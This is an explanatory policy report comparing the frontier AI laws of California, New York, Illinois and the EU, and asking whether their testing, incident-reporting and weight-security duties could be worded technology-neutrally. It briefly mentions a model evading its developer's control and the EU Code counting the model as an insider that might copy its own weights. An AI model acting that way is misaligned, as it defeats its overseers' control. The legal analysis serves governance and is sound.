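# Can evaluation, incident reporting and security duties for frontier AI be written technology-neutrally?

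## The three duties and what "technology-neutral" means

A technology-neutral law names an effect, an activity or a function, but no particular technology. Murder is the textbook case, because the offence is the same whether the killer used poison or a car. An AI-specific law names AI models, AI systems or the companies that build them. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted AI-specific laws for the developers of the most capable models since September 2025, and the European Union has had rules for such developers since 2024. These laws share three kinds of duty: to assess models for dangerous capabilities, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model files from theft. Some lawyers and think tanks hold that these duties did not require AI-specific laws, because general law could impose them or already does. Whether they are right depends on how the duties are worded,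 which in turn depends on a few technical terms.

### Models, compute and weights

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, feed it text, images and other data, and let an automatic procedure adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. These numbers, called the model weights, scale the signals that pass from unit to unit and so determine how an input becomes an output, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The weights are stored in a file that a company may spend a great deal of money to produce. This matters to lawyers because anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, without the filters and monitoring that the developer places around its own service.

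Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model, but it is an indirect and contested measure of danger.

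A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), policymakers use the phrase for a small group of models that could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the difficulty is defining that group neither too broadly nor too narrowly. California's legislature defined it in three steps, set out in the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning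 by the developer. A court would have to interpret the wording of the first two definitions, while the third adds a numerical threshold. New York's code, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), repeats all three.

### What the duties require

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out, or substantially help a person carry out, an act of mass harm such as making a weapon or a major cyberattack. Testers may ask the model questions about growing a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or give it access to a practice network and see whether it breaks in. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers these evaluations in the most detail. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists what evaluators should have under the Code where the risk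 assessment calls for it: versions of the model with minimal guardrails, if they exist; the model's documentation and earlier test results; enough staff and computing power; and access well before release, with at least twenty business days recommended.

California's law is looser. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, checks models against them and responds to the results. The statute prescribes no test, so the developer is bound by its own framework, and Kodama and Chen point out that breaking it can cost up to one million dollars per violation. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of models it has not released. The developer must send summaries of any assessment of the risks from such use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

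The California and New York statutes define the "catastrophic risk" that this testing looks for as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form do not count. The EU's list adds harmful manipulation, and CSIS judges the European rules broader than those of any American state in the models, dangers and injuries they cover.

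The reporting duty is mostly about deadlines. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute mostly limits the term to events that hurt somebody. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU Code sets the deadline by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

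On security, California and New York require large developers to describe and follow their practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by outsiders or their own people. The word "unreleased" excludes the weights that several companies publish. Signatories of the EU Code must also name the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and the Code counts the model itself as an insider, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere.

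### The four benchmark laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, but its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As of December 2026, it is the only one of the three state laws in force. It may soon change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also proposed emergency shutdown powers, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

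New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these brought the Act into line with California's. The compute and revenue thresholds are now identical. The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) still differs from California's law in small ways that matter in practice. It requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", sets a shorter reporting deadline, and puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of the scheme. The department also has broad power to write rules.

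Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds its scope and substance very similar to those of the other two laws, with one prominent exception. Every year, a large developer must pay an independent third party to audit its compliance. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

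The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems and their uses, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with the strictest rules for those that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it adequately. The EU requires this work directly, whereas the states require a developer to follow its own plan. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

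Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI framework in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and all three U.S. states let a developer meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, should any appear. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three statutes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends their common design, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument only partly supports neutrality, because the statutes leave the methods open but name the technology.

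### Two meanings of neutrality

People use "technology-neutral" for two different things, and debates about AI law slide between them.

A law can be neutral between AI and everything else, in which case it does not mention AI and applies to an AI developer on the same terms as a hospital or a chemical plant. One example is a law that requires every company to notify people when it loses their personal data. A law can also name AI but be neutral among AI techniques, so that the same rule applies to a neural network and to a program built from hand-written rules. Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) calls the first "technology indifference" and the second "implementation neutrality". A technology-indifferent law is also neutral among AI techniques.

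The EU AI Act regulates AI specifically, so it aims only to be neutral among AI techniques. The European Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that the definition of an AI system should be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", and the final definition covers both machine learning and older logic-based methods. The duties depend on how a system is used, so software that marks exams or sorts job applications can fall under the high-risk rules whichever AI technique it uses. During the drafting, some opponents accused the Act of abandoning neutrality because it covered more than opaque machine-learning systems. Limiting it to those systems would have singled out one technique, making the Act less neutral among AI techniques and no more neutral between AI and other technologies.

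The chapter on general-purpose models gave critics a better case. France, Germany and Italy opposed it in 2023, arguing that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, call the compute thresholds a significant shift away from neutrality and doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. They wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, on a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, but their point about compute can be judged independently of that support. They also want to extend neutrality to business arrangements, so that the law would not favour one way of dividing work among model makers, cloud platforms and the companies that build products on top of them.

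The American state laws are neutral in neither sense. They apply only to AI, and within AI only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A specialised chemistry model that could design a nerve agent would most likely fall outside them, since it is not general-purpose and probably took less computation to train.

### The case for neutrality and the case against

The oldest argument for technology-neutral wording is that it lasts. Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) identifies four problems that new technology creates for law. The technology may need a rule of its own to ban, restrict or encourage it; it may be unclear how existing rules apply; those rules may cover too much or too little; or they may become obsolete. A statute written to cover sending documents, instead of only faxing them, still applies after fax machines fall out of use.

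The other main argument for neutrality is equal treatment. If two companies cause the same injury, it is hard to see why they should face different rules because one used a neural network and the other a spreadsheet. Neutral rules also keep legislators from favouring particular technologies. The usual example is emissions trading, in which the state limits carbon emissions and lets companies find the cheapest way to cut them. Reed distinguished between wanting neutrality so that the law lasts as technology changes and wanting it so that innovators have room. In the debates over the AI Act, both industry and civil society groups asked for neutrality, but industry mostly wanted room to innovate, while civil society groups mostly wanted the law to last.

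European telecoms law is the standard example of successful technology-neutral drafting. The EU's 2002 framework applied the same principles to competing kinds of network and has adapted fairly well as the networks changed. Telecoms networks carry messages, so drafters could name that function and expect it to stay the same. A general-purpose model has no single function, so drafters who want neutral words for it have to find an equally stable effect or activity. Most of the difficulty in rewriting the three duties comes from finding one.

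The first complaint against technology-neutral rules is that they are vague. General wording shifts decisions from the legislature to whoever interprets it, whether a regulator, a court or a private standards body, and until they do, a company cannot be sure what it must do. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), suggested ways to manage this. A legislature can put the general rule in the statute and the technical detail in lower rules that are easier to change. Courts can interpret the text in light of its purpose. A law can also carry an expiry date so that it has to be reviewed.

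Others object that neutral wording can hide political choices. Paul Ohm, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), argued that technology-specific laws have a democratic merit because they go out of date, which forces the legislature to decide whether the old bargain should cover the new technology. Under a neutral statute, surveillance powers extend to new technology without a vote. Brad Greenberg argued in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), about US copyright, that lawmakers who write for unforeseeable inventions decide how to treat them before anybody knows what they do. The AI Act raises a similar problem because private European standards bodies turn its general requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications, and some of their choices about acceptable risk are political.

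The AI Act is evidence that neutral wording can miss some risks. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by intended use, so it had no place for a model without one. When ChatGPT and its rivals spread at the end of 2022, legislators added a chapter that named a particular kind of AI rather than keep the scheme purely use-based. The chapter widened the Act's reach, and without it the law would have been badly out of date on the day it entered into force. This technology-specific rule made the statute more durable, whereas advocates of neutrality would expect such a rule to make it less durable.

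The 2021 draft's failure is only limited evidence against technology-neutral rules. The draft failed because it based its rules on intended use, and general-purpose models have no fixed use. Rules based on what a product can do, or on how much harm could result, would have been just as neutral and might have covered these models. The new chapter's 10^25 threshold can also become outdated, which is why the Commission has the power to amend it without a new act of parliament.

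### The argument that AI should not be regulated as such

The most sweeping version of the neutral position comes from AEI, which also published Bailey's report. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), which appeared days after the US Senate struck out a proposed limit on state AI laws, argues that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. On this view, "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that cannot define what to regulate. The article quotes the definition of an AI system in Colorado's law on AI discrimination and challenges the reader to "try excluding an ordinary light switch" from it. Because technologies change while human interests do not, it reasons, the law should punish bad outcomes whatever the means, as it already does by forbidding killing, whether with a hammer or with a machine that runs AI.

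The objection that a definition of AI could cover a light switch is fair against broad AI statutes but much weaker against the frontier laws. Those laws open with almost the same definition, but its later steps exclude a light switch by requiring training on a broad data set with 10^26 operations.

The deeper weakness is that punishing outcomes serves a different purpose from the three duties. Testing, reporting and guarding weights are all meant to happen before a catastrophe, whereas murder law doesn't require anyone to check whether a product could kill. General law does contain many precautionary duties, such as those in food and workplace safety, which could support the case for neutrality, but the article doesn't use them. Its argument rests instead on the judgments that the chance of AI killing people is tiny and that delaying AI will probably cause more deaths than rules like New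 York's would prevent, and it gives no figures for either.

Australia's government took a milder form of the same position in December 2025, when it chose to rely mainly on existing law. The question has reached the courts in the United States, where California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's general law on unfair competition and public nuisance. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments", and that waiting until the damage is done is a losing strategy whether or not they succeed.

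### A test for general wording

Any legal duty has five parts: who is covered, what triggers the duty, what act it requires, what standard the act must meet, and who receives the act or enforces the duty. Breaking California's three duties into these parts shows which parts involve AI.

| Part | Evaluate | Report incidents | Protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Any frontier developer | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
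| Trigger | Having a frontier model; releasing it or using it extensively in-house | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Holding unreleased weights |
| Act required | Publish and follow a plan for finding dangerous capabilities; summarise results at release | File a report | Publish and follow a plan for securing the weights |
| Standard | Thresholds that the developer sets | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Practices that the developer chooses |
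| Recipient or enforcer | The public, the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general | The Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases police or another suitable authority | The public, the attorney general |

The AI content is almost entirely in the top two rows. The duty to publish a safety plan and keep to it could apply just as well to a dam operator. The EU's Article 55 puts more AI content in the act required, because providers must carry out model evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

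General wording can go wrong in three ways in each of the five parts. It can cover too much, so that a duty meant for a handful of companies applies to thousands. It can cover too little, or it can be so vague that even a careful company with a good lawyer cannot tell what to do. The last problem is easy to overlook because vague words seem to cover everything.

The test is easier to see in a law unrelated to AI, the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic signatures and records as valid as paper ones. The Act also imposes a duty on businesses that are required by statute to give consumers information in writing, such as the terms of a loan. To send that information electronically, a business must first get the consumer's consent in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that the consumer can open the electronic version.

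The statute clearly covers anyone whom another law already requires to give a consumer something in writing, and it applies when they choose to send it electronically. Congress defined "electronic" broadly, listing digital, magnetic, wireless, optical and "similar" capabilities, so the word covers smartphone apps that did not exist in 2000. Because the definition was too broad in places, Congress added exceptions for wills, eviction notices, utility cut-offs and a few other documents. The required act is also fairly clear, but the standard for meeting it is not. The statute does not specify, for example, whether a click on an emailed link can "reasonably demonstrate" that someone can read the attachment. It also does not set up a regulator to settle such questions, and a contract does not fail merely because the business skipped the demonstration.

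Utah had tried the opposite approach in its Digital Signature Act of 1995, which prescribed one method, public-key cryptography, with licensed authorities to vouch for each key. It was clear what complied, but few people used it, and the state repealed the act in 2006. E-SIGN largely bars states from giving one signing technology a higher legal status than others.

E-SIGN is neutral only among electronic techniques, as the AI Act is only among AI techniques, and it still names electronic records. English law did not need to name them. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2019 that an electronic signature could already be valid under existing law if the signer intended to authenticate the document. Judges had spent a couple of centuries deciding cases about crosses, initials and rubber stamps, and could treat a typed name the same way.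 Those cases had clarified vague wording, and a wrong decision might lose someone a contract. Courts have no comparable cases on what counts as an adequate test of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon.

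## Deciding who is covered without naming AI

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is built, so frontier laws base their duties on something easier to measure. The options are training compute, company revenue, research spending, measured capability and the hazard itself. A drafter can state any of these without mentioning AI, but the wording then also covers other people, from a handful to most of the economy.

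California's statute roughly specifies what makes a good trigger. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the officials who review the law's definitions each year must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer. Those criteria would suit any industry, but they leave out how closely the trigger follows the danger and for how long.

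### The thresholds in force and in Congress

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test | Duties at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California and New York, frontier developer | 10^26 | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| California and New York, large frontier developer | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Also a published framework |
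| FRONTIER Act bill, frontier developer | 10^26 | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large | 10^26 | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large | 10^26 | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

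The revenue test was a late addition to California's bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a $100 million threshold to spare smaller startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. According to a later committee analysis, they also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and substituted yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Only the legislature can now change California's threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, on grounds that include benchmark results and the number of business users.

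New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if they cost more than $5 million to train. The amendments of March 2026 replaced these spending thresholds with California's definitions and removed the distillation clause.

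Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would displace parts of the state laws, and it divides developers into the three tiers shown above, with roughly five companies in the top one. An earlier draft relied on revenue alone, so a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties under the bill. One example is Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025 before it had a product. The bill's lowest tier has no financial test, and its spending test counts development costs regardless of how the company accounts for them.

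### How a compute threshold ages

Compute does well on the first of California's criteria, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But engineers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given model falls about sixfold a year. If that pace holds, a model that took 10^26 operations can be matched with about 1.7 x 10^25 after one year and 2.8 x 10^24 after two. The requirement drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6), or 2.1 years if the fall is only threefold a year. Most legislatures take longer than either period to revise a statute.

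On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts that stage too, so Anthropic's number and the statutory one measure roughly the same thing. A commenter there had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 x 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post. The revision suggests that the external verification California's criteria call for would be hard.

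In that case, SB 53's remaining coverage depends on its distinction between companies and models. A single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and that status does not expire. The same commenter pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

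Most of the duties, however, depend on whether a model is a frontier model. California requires a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified frontier model", according to the National Law Review. The summaries of risk from internal use also concern a developer's frontier models, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, as do the statutory definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. If a Claude model took 8 x 10^25 operations to train, Anthropic would not have to report to California when it released the model, or if thieves took the weights and somebody died as a result. The EU would still cover that model, since 8 x 10^25 is eight times its threshold. A company that reached the frontier without ever crossing 10^26 operations would have no duties under California's law.

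LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the expert report behind SB 53, warned that efficiency gains and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models were below the American compute threshold although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026, California's governor proposed baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, according to the announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which contains no compute figure.

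Lowering the threshold every year would not be enough, because legislators have two aims that can require moving it in opposite directions. To cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training gets more efficient. To cover only the most capable models of the day, it may have to rise as companies spend more. The word "frontier" suggests the second aim, while the definition of catastrophic risk suggests the first.

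A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to write without naming AI. A statute could cover "any person who performs more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a year". That would include Bitcoin miners, who earn coins by having machines guess numbers. In 2025 the Bitcoin network made around 10^21 guesses a second, each of which takes a few thousand integer operations, so a miner with one percent of the network would pass the threshold in about an hour. Changing the text to "operations to produce a single computer program or data file" excludes the miners. It also excludes scientific computing, since a machine performing 10^18 operations a second, about the speed of the largest public supercomputers, would need three years to reach the threshold on one job.

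The reworded clause would apply to AI developers and almost nobody else. But removing the word gains the drafter very little, because the clause would go out of date just as the present one does, and a reader would have to know about AI to understand why the legislature had chosen that number.

### Revenue

California's revenue test is already technology-neutral. A company meets it if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and the same wording would work in a law on any industry. On its own, the test would cover every company in the Fortune 1000, including supermarkets and hospital chains.

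Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it has very little to do with whether the company's product could kill people. It therefore works as a second filter, after another criterion has picked out the right industry. Even then it lags, because a company that starts selling a dangerous product in January is judged on last year's revenue until December. Outsiders can check the figure for listed companies but usually have to rely on what private laboratories report.

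### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, offer the most developed alternative to using compute to decide who is covered. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations, whatever the properties of any particular model.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it "thought" for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Capability had started to depend on computing power used after training, which a training threshold does not count.

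Counting the computing used in training also gets harder. The law has to settle whether to include the computing used when one model generates training data for another, and whether a failed run counts twice when engineers restart it. Some models may eventually keep learning after release, in which case nearly all the computing used to run them could count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer these questions, but they worry that each state will answer differently and that companies will count their computing in ways that keep them just below the threshold. Regulators would then be pushed into auditing training runs with no gain in safety.

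Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no rule about models would cover. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and build its own model with it, or an employee might sabotage the systems a laboratory uses to monitor its own work. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. The two writers think frontier AI resembles banking, and they cite banking law as a precedent. A failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank itself. By contrast, American law regulates drugs product by product, because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

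Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". Once a company is covered, the law no longer needs to define a new model. It can require the company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it has found and how it looked for them. This would close the gap in SB 53 that Kaplan's statement exposes, because Anthropic would have to make disclosures about all its models.

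Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might split their research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that with so few companies at the frontier a sham would be easy to spot. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. The compute needed for any given capability falls sixfold each year, so the objection they leave unanswered is a large part of the problem.

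A spending threshold also goes out of date. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic was already building frontier models in 2023, but a $1 billion threshold would probably have missed it. By 2026 the same threshold would catch companies some way behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to adjust a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold. They may be right, but if spending grows fourfold a year, the threshold would still need regular review.

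Their clause is also less simple than it looks, because it defines covered research partly by the aim of producing reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company can dispute whether its research has that aim in a way that it cannot dispute an operation count. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ball now works at OpenAI, which would be among the first companies in scope. Ball wrote the paper proposing the clause before joining OpenAI.

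### A spending threshold for every industry

A rule can regulate the company and still be technology-specific. The sample clause, for example, refers to AI and even to neural networks. Without those words, it would read something like "any person that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on research and development in the preceding calendar year".

That sentence covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also covers Merck, which reported about $18 billion of research spending in 2024, along with Johnson & Johnson ($17 billion), Pfizer ($11 billion) and Eli Lilly ($11 billion). Among car makers, it covers Volkswagen, which spends more than $20 billion a year, General Motors ($9 billion), Ford ($8 billion), Toyota, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla. It also covers Boeing, Intel and Samsung. In total, it covers well over a hundred companies, almost none of which has a product that resembles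 a frontier model.

Raising the research-spending threshold does not properly separate frontier AI developers from other companies. Merck reported about $30 billion in research spending for 2023, because it had to count its purchases of other companies' experimental drugs as research. A $25 billion threshold that year would have covered Merck but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

A drafter could exempt companies whose products already need a regulator's approval before sale. In the United States, this would exempt aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies, and most of drug makers' business, because the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. It would not exempt car makers, which certify their own vehicles against federal standards without prior approval. Ford, for example, would have to publish a plan for finding catastrophic capabilities in its vehicles.

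The version that works best counts spending on computing used to develop products. A $1 billion threshold excludes drug makers and most car makers but covers the large AI developers and a few companies, such as Tesla, that train their own driving software. This wording has the same weakness as the neutral compute clause: it picks out AI only because AI is currently the expensive use of computers. It would also miss a laboratory that got good results cheaply.

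### Measured capability

A trigger based on what a model can do would match the danger most closely, but it would be difficult in practice because somebody has to choose a measure of capability and defend it in court.

Some general indices combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on one such index, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a statute set its threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was above it. Because the index measures general skill, it could also miss a dangerous specialised chemistry model, just as the American compute threshold does.

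In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits on development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Loss is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track. Kaplan objected that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

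A drafter can avoid indices by describing the dangerous ability itself, as in "any product that can give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people". This wording is fully neutral because it describes a function without naming a technology. It might cover a bench-top DNA synthesiser or a chemistry program, and perhaps it should. It would not cover a good textbook if the drafter kept the state laws' exclusion for information that is already public.

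This wording fails California's first criterion completely, because a developer can learn whether its product has the ability only by building and testing it. It also gives developers good reason not to look for dangerous properties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan observe, because finding them would bring the developer under the law. The public depends on those same developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A capability trigger can still decide what a company must do after a finding, such as tighten its security, provided that a cruder trigger has already required the company to look.

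### The hazard itself, and the tonnage rule in REACH

The broadest neutral trigger would use the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk without its references to AI. It would cover any person whose activity creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Operators of chemical plants, dams, airlines, football stadiums and electricity grids would all qualify, as would, on some readings, any cloud provider that hosts a hospital network. Most of these operators already have safety duties under other laws.

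The word "foreseeable" is hard to apply to AI developers. A company that sincerely believes its model is very unlikely to kill anyone would conclude that the duty does not apply, so it would never run the tests that might change its mind. Older hazard laws avoid this problem by measuring something physical. Under the American workplace rule on dangerous chemical processes, a site that has 1,500 pounds of chlorine in one process is covered, whatever its managers think of the risk. Nobody has found a measure that tracks the danger of AI as well as pounds of chlorine track the danger of a chemical process, so legislators fell back on compute.

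The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, shows how a crude proxy can be made to work. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it. The company must supply more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes it must also assess the substance's safety. The regulation uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure, on the reasoning that more people come into contact with a substance made in bulk. Tonnage is a poor guide to toxicity, so companies need permission at any tonnage for substances on the EU's authorisation list, which includes some that cause cancer.

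Two of these features already have counterparts in frontier AI law. The FRONTIER Act's tiers work like tonnage bands, with duties that increase with company size. The Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 works like the authorisation list. California has no such power, so a model below its threshold stays uncovered until the legislature changes the number, even if the model proves dangerous. This power would be the most useful feature for California to borrow, and a drafter could define the grounds for using it by function, with the capability clause above.

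The proxy itself transfers less well to AI. Customs officers can weigh benzene, and a tonne of it is as toxic now as it was in 2006, so the EU has never had to lower the tonnage bands to account for rising toxicity. REACH is also neutral only in the narrower sense that it treats all chemical substances alike, from solvents to dyes. It still names chemicals as its subject, just as a frontier law with a compute threshold, tiers and an override would name AI.

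## Writing the evaluation duty as a general duty to test

Once a law defines who is covered, it must specify what they have to do to find out whether their product is dangerous. The EU and California do this very differently.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act lists no tests and sets no pass mark. Signatories of the Code of Practice must define risk tiers by measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, as Kodama and Chen note, unless the new model counts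 as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Commission expects a company that stays outside the Code to explain why its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures.

California's SB 53 holds a large developer only to its own published framework, so a company that committed in its framework to a single multiple-choice test could meet the law's testing requirement by running that test. Article 55 is therefore harder for a general clause to match, because the clause would have to require developers to test and to test well.

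### Inside a dangerous-capability evaluation

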